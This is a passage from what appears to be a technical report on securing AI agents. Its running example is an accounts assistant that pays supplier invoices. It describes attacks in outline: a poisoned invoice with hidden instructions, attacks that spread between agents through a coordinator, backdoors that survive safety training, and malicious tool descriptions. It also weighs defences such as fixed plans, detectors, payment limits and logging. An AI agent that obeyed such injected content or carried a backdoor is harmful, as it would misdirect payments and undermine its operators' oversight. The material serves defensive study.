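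Sun, Chang and colleagues argue that limiting what a system may do works better than cleaning its inputs. They borrow a formula for the capacity of a communication channel:

C = B · log₂(1 + S/N)

In their version, C is the harm an attacker can cause, B represents the actions the system allows, and S/N is the strength of the attack. The larger S/N is, the less a small reduction in it lowers C, while setting B to zero stops the harm completely. The conclusion is plausible, but the formula is an analogy, and nothing shows that real harm follows a logarithm.

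Their experiments do not test the claim either. The system-level defences in their prompt injection tests were mostly detectors, and all the injections were text. The best of them, DataSentinel, caught every attack with a 1 per cent false-positive rate, but Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attack later bypassed it in every case. Progent and COBRA provide better evidence for limits, because they restrict actions directly and held up in the tests described earlier.

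The experiments show that combining defences can help. Cleaning up images and filtering outputs cut the success rate of jailbreaks that used altered images to 2.5 per cent or less. When attackers made coordinated changes to an image and its text, compressing the image and correcting the text raised retrieval accuracy from 6.6 per cent to only about 50 per cent.

### What each defence covers

The next table applies the report's evidence to the five kinds of attack. "Guaranteed" means software rules out the outcome in brackets, as long as its assumptions hold. "Reduced" means the defence should make some attacks fail. "Untouched" means the defence does not address how the attack works.

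| Defence | Perturbation | Prompt injection | Deceptive interface | Memory poisoning | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image clean-up or hardened encoder | Reduced | Untouched | Untouched | Reduced | Untouched |
| Randomised smoothing | Guaranteed (tiny changes) | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Injection detector | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Untouched | Untouched |
| Training the model | Untouched | Reduced | Untouched | Reduced | Untouched |
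| Plan fixed in advance | Guaranteed (no added steps) | Guaranteed (no added steps) | Untouched | Guaranteed (no added steps) | Guaranteed (no added steps) |
| Action monitor | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Untouched | Reduced |
| Memory write rules | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Guaranteed (stored account) | Untouched |
| Payment limits outside the agent | Guaranteed (payee) | Guaranteed (payee) | Guaranteed (payee) | Guaranteed (payee) | Guaranteed (payee) |
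| Approval by a clerk | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced |

Some reductions are small, like SnapGuard's in the adaptive pop-up tests.

The branch steering attacks showed that a fixed plan does not control what a planned click does. The plan's guarantee against backdoors also depends on the backdoor being in the quarantined model, not the planner.

Payment limits have the widest guarantee because they check the final request, regardless of what led to it. But they guarantee only that the money goes to an approved payee. No defence in the table guarantees the correct amount, which normally comes from the invoice.

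### A poisoned invoice, step by step

Suppose the company owes its printer €1,840, and an attacker sends a photographed invoice in the printer's name. It gives the attacker's bank account and tells the assistant to save that account for future payments. It also contains a perturbation intended to make the model read the amount as €4,840. A full design could handle the invoice as follows:

1. **Labelling.** Software stores the original photograph and labels it as outside content. This costs only some storage, and several later checks depend on the label.

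2. **Planning.** The planner receives only the clerk's typed request. It plans to read the supplier and amount, look up the stored account and pay. The instruction on the invoice cannot add a step. In the COBRA test, this kind of separation cost Claude Sonnet 5 about a quarter of the tasks it could otherwise complete. The cost should be lower here, because a programmer could write and test one plan for all routine invoices.

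3. **Detection.** A small detector looks for instructions in the photograph. If it had the same error rates as BrowseSafe-Guard on screenshots, it would miss about 7 per cent of attacks and raise about 12 false alarms a week on 200 harmless invoices. An alarm therefore sends an invoice to the clerk only if it names a new account, as this one does.

4. **Reading.** Two models with unrelated vision encoders read the invoice, and each may return only a supplier, an amount and an account number. If the perturbation deceives just one of them, the amounts differ and the clerk checks the photograph. This doubles the computation for reading, and blurred photographs will also cause disagreements. If the perturbation deceives both models, €4,840 goes on to the next step.

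5. **Comparison.** Software finds a purchase order for €1,840 and stops the payment. It also finds that the account on the invoice differs from the stored one. The company has to keep accurate orders in a system that the assistant cannot change.

6. **Memory.** The write rule refuses to replace the stored account and records the new one as a proposed change. Every genuine change of account will need a human check too.

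7. **Approval.** Software shows the clerk both discrepancies. The clerk phones the printer, using a number from the company's own records because the one on the invoice may be the attacker's. This takes staff time and delays the payment.

8. **Payment.** The printer confirms the debt and its old account, and the clerk approves €1,840. Software checks the outgoing request against that approval before releasing it. The bank separately refuses any payee that is not on its own list.

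Nobody has tested this whole design, and multiplying the published miss rates of its parts would assume the independence that Yang's judges lacked.

The attack fails even if the detector misses it and both models misread the amount. The clerk matters more than the detector or the models, because if the attacker persuades the clerk that the new account is genuine, the clerk may approve both the change to the record and the new payee at the bank.

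Without a purchase order, the assistant will also overpay if both models misread the amount as a higher figure that is still below the limit. The money would go to the printer's stored account, so the attacker gains only if they are the printer.

### Attacks that pass between agents

A larger company might divide the work among a reading agent, a payment agent and a coordinator. One agent's output then becomes another's input, so an attack can spread.

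In *Hierarchical Attacks for Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) attacked a team of one coordinating agent and six specialists that answered questions about photographs. Their attacks changed the inputs, the communication between agents or the agents' reasoning. The most successful attack inserted false reasoning steps, and in the weakest set-up it made 78.3 per cent of the team's previously correct answers wrong.

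In 58.8 per cent of the failures caused by attacks on the inputs, several agents gave matching or mutually consistent wrong answers, so a vote among them would probably not have corrected the error. *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems* (2025) similarly points out that when one agent checks another's work, an attack that compromises both removes the check.

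The 78.3 per cent figure overstates what an outsider could do. Someone who sends an invoice cannot normally edit the agents' reasoning. Some input attacks also changed the user's question, for example from asking which animal a woman was riding to asking the colour of her horse. The experiments used older models, measured wrong answers rather than harmful actions, and did not test any defences.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested a defence in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* and showed that a team of agents can be insecure even when CaMeL protects every agent in it. In their example, a coordinator asks one agent for information about job applicants and another to send a summary to a colleague. The applicant database contains an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinator's own plan does not change, but it pastes the summary, including the instruction, into its request to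 the sending agent. That agent treats the whole request as coming from its user and adds emailing the outsider to its plan.

In the earlier notation, a secure plan is Π = P(u, T), where u is the trusted request and T describes the tools. Here the sending agent's request contains outside content d, so the plan becomes P(u + d, T). To prevent this, multi-CaMeL splits each message into two parts. The instruction contains only trusted text, and outside content travels separately as a labelled value that the receiving planner never reads. The accounts coordinator would send "pay this amount to the stored account", with the amount attached as a value.

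Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on five models, with 949 attack cases each. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9 per cent of cases with no defence, 0.2 per cent when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and 0.0 per cent with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past separate protection used the weakness just described. However, the attacks were not adapted to the defence, and none succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without protection. These results are a weaker reason to trust multi-CaMeL than its design, which keeps outside content away from every planner.

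Most of the drop in task completion comes from protecting the individual agents. On 112 professional tasks, protecting each agent separately lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 and 0.85 points, respectively.

The guarantee covers teams in which each agent takes requests from only one other agent. It does not cover agents that share a memory or message each other freely, and outside content can still steer the team between planned branches. Signing messages does not fill this gap. Chu notes that a signature prevents impersonation but does not stop a compromised agent from signing a harmful message.

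### Backdoored models and tools

One way to prevent backdoors is to find the poisoned examples before training. Sun, Chang and colleagues tested this on data for image generators. They checked how well each picture matched its caption, which caught 77.2 per cent of the poisoned examples but also flagged 19 per cent of the clean ones. Comparing the pictures' visual features caught every poisoned example from one attack but only 26 per cent from another. A company that buys a finished model usually cannot run either check, because it does not have the training data.

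They also report that JPEG compression stopped "test-time backdoors", which are perturbations that work on an unaltered model. The result therefore does not apply to behaviour that somebody has trained into a model.

Further training may not remove a backdoor from a model. Chu cites work by Hubinger and colleagues in which triggers survived standard safety training. Chu recommends using models of verified origin, auditing any fine-tuning, inspecting the model's internal workings and monitoring its behaviour over time. But the survey found no benchmark for testing these measures against dormant attacks, and Chu accepts that a trigger nobody tries could remain.

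Tools can be malicious too. Many agents connect to them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. Chu describes an incident in which a compromised email tool added a hidden recipient to outgoing messages. In a preliminary scan, Hou and colleagues found malicious instructions in the tool descriptions of 5 per cent of the MCP servers they examined. The planner reads these descriptions, so they can corrupt even a plan fixed in advance.

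Chu's defence for tools combines signed descriptions, a separate sandbox for each server, a log of every call and a check that each tool still matches its approved version. For that check, Chu proposes an Agent Bill of Materials, an inventory that lists each model, prompt and tool with its version, permissions and hash. A changed hash would reveal that a tool had been altered after approval, but this check would miss a tool that was malicious from the start, or a remote service that changed its behaviour but kept the same description.

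For the accounts assistant, the danger depends on which component is backdoored. A backdoored reading model can return a false amount, but checking it against a purchase order or the output of a model from a second supplier may expose the error. A backdoored planner can write a harmful plan, so a single plan written by a programmer would be safer. The most dangerous component is the software that connects to the bank, because it could change a payment after every other check, when only a limit set at the bank would still apply.

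### Logging and recovery

After a fraudulent payment, the company has to work out which layer failed, and ordinary agent logs may not be enough. Chu cites a test by Garcia and colleagues in which every framework lost at least 30 per cent of the evidence needed to reconstruct what caused an action.

For each payment, the accounts assistant's log should contain the original photograph, the values each model read, the plan, the memory entries used and their sources, the versions of all models and tools, the exact request and the name of the person who approved it. Software outside the agent should write the log, because a compromised agent could leave things out. The log will contain bank details, so the company also has to restrict who can read it.

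The speed of detection affects the size of the loss. A limit on each payment does not cap the total, because an attacker can make many small payments. If the bank also enforces a daily limit D on payments without human approval, and the company notices the fraud after t days, then

loss ≤ D · t

With a daily limit of €20,000 and detection after three days, the loss from these payments cannot exceed €60,000. Comparing payments with purchase orders every evening could reduce that maximum to €20,000. Chen, Liu and colleagues recommend reversible actions where possible. The assistant could prepare payments as drafts and release them together at the end of the day, giving staff time to cancel any suspicious ones.

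Sun, Chang and colleagues propose shutting a system down automatically when the estimated harm H reaches a critical level. They estimate H as

H = (malicious responses among the last K high-risk requests) / K

This would react too slowly for payments. With K = 100 and a critical level of 5 per cent, the system would continue after four recognised frauds. A company would do better to suspend payments after one confirmed case. Attackers might also trigger shutdowns to disrupt the business, so staff need a way to pay urgent invoices by hand.

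The proposal also allows a compromised component to erase its own state, which could destroy the evidence needed for recovery. It would be safer to cut off the assistant's access at the bank and preserve its memory and logs. Staff can then trace the affected payments and repair the memory, as described earlier. They can also replace any passwords the assistant could read.

Before restoring access, the company should replay the attack and reworded versions of it against the repaired system. Chen, Liu and colleagues recommend repeating such tests after every update and keeping model and tool versions unchanged between updates, because a later change can reopen an old weakness.
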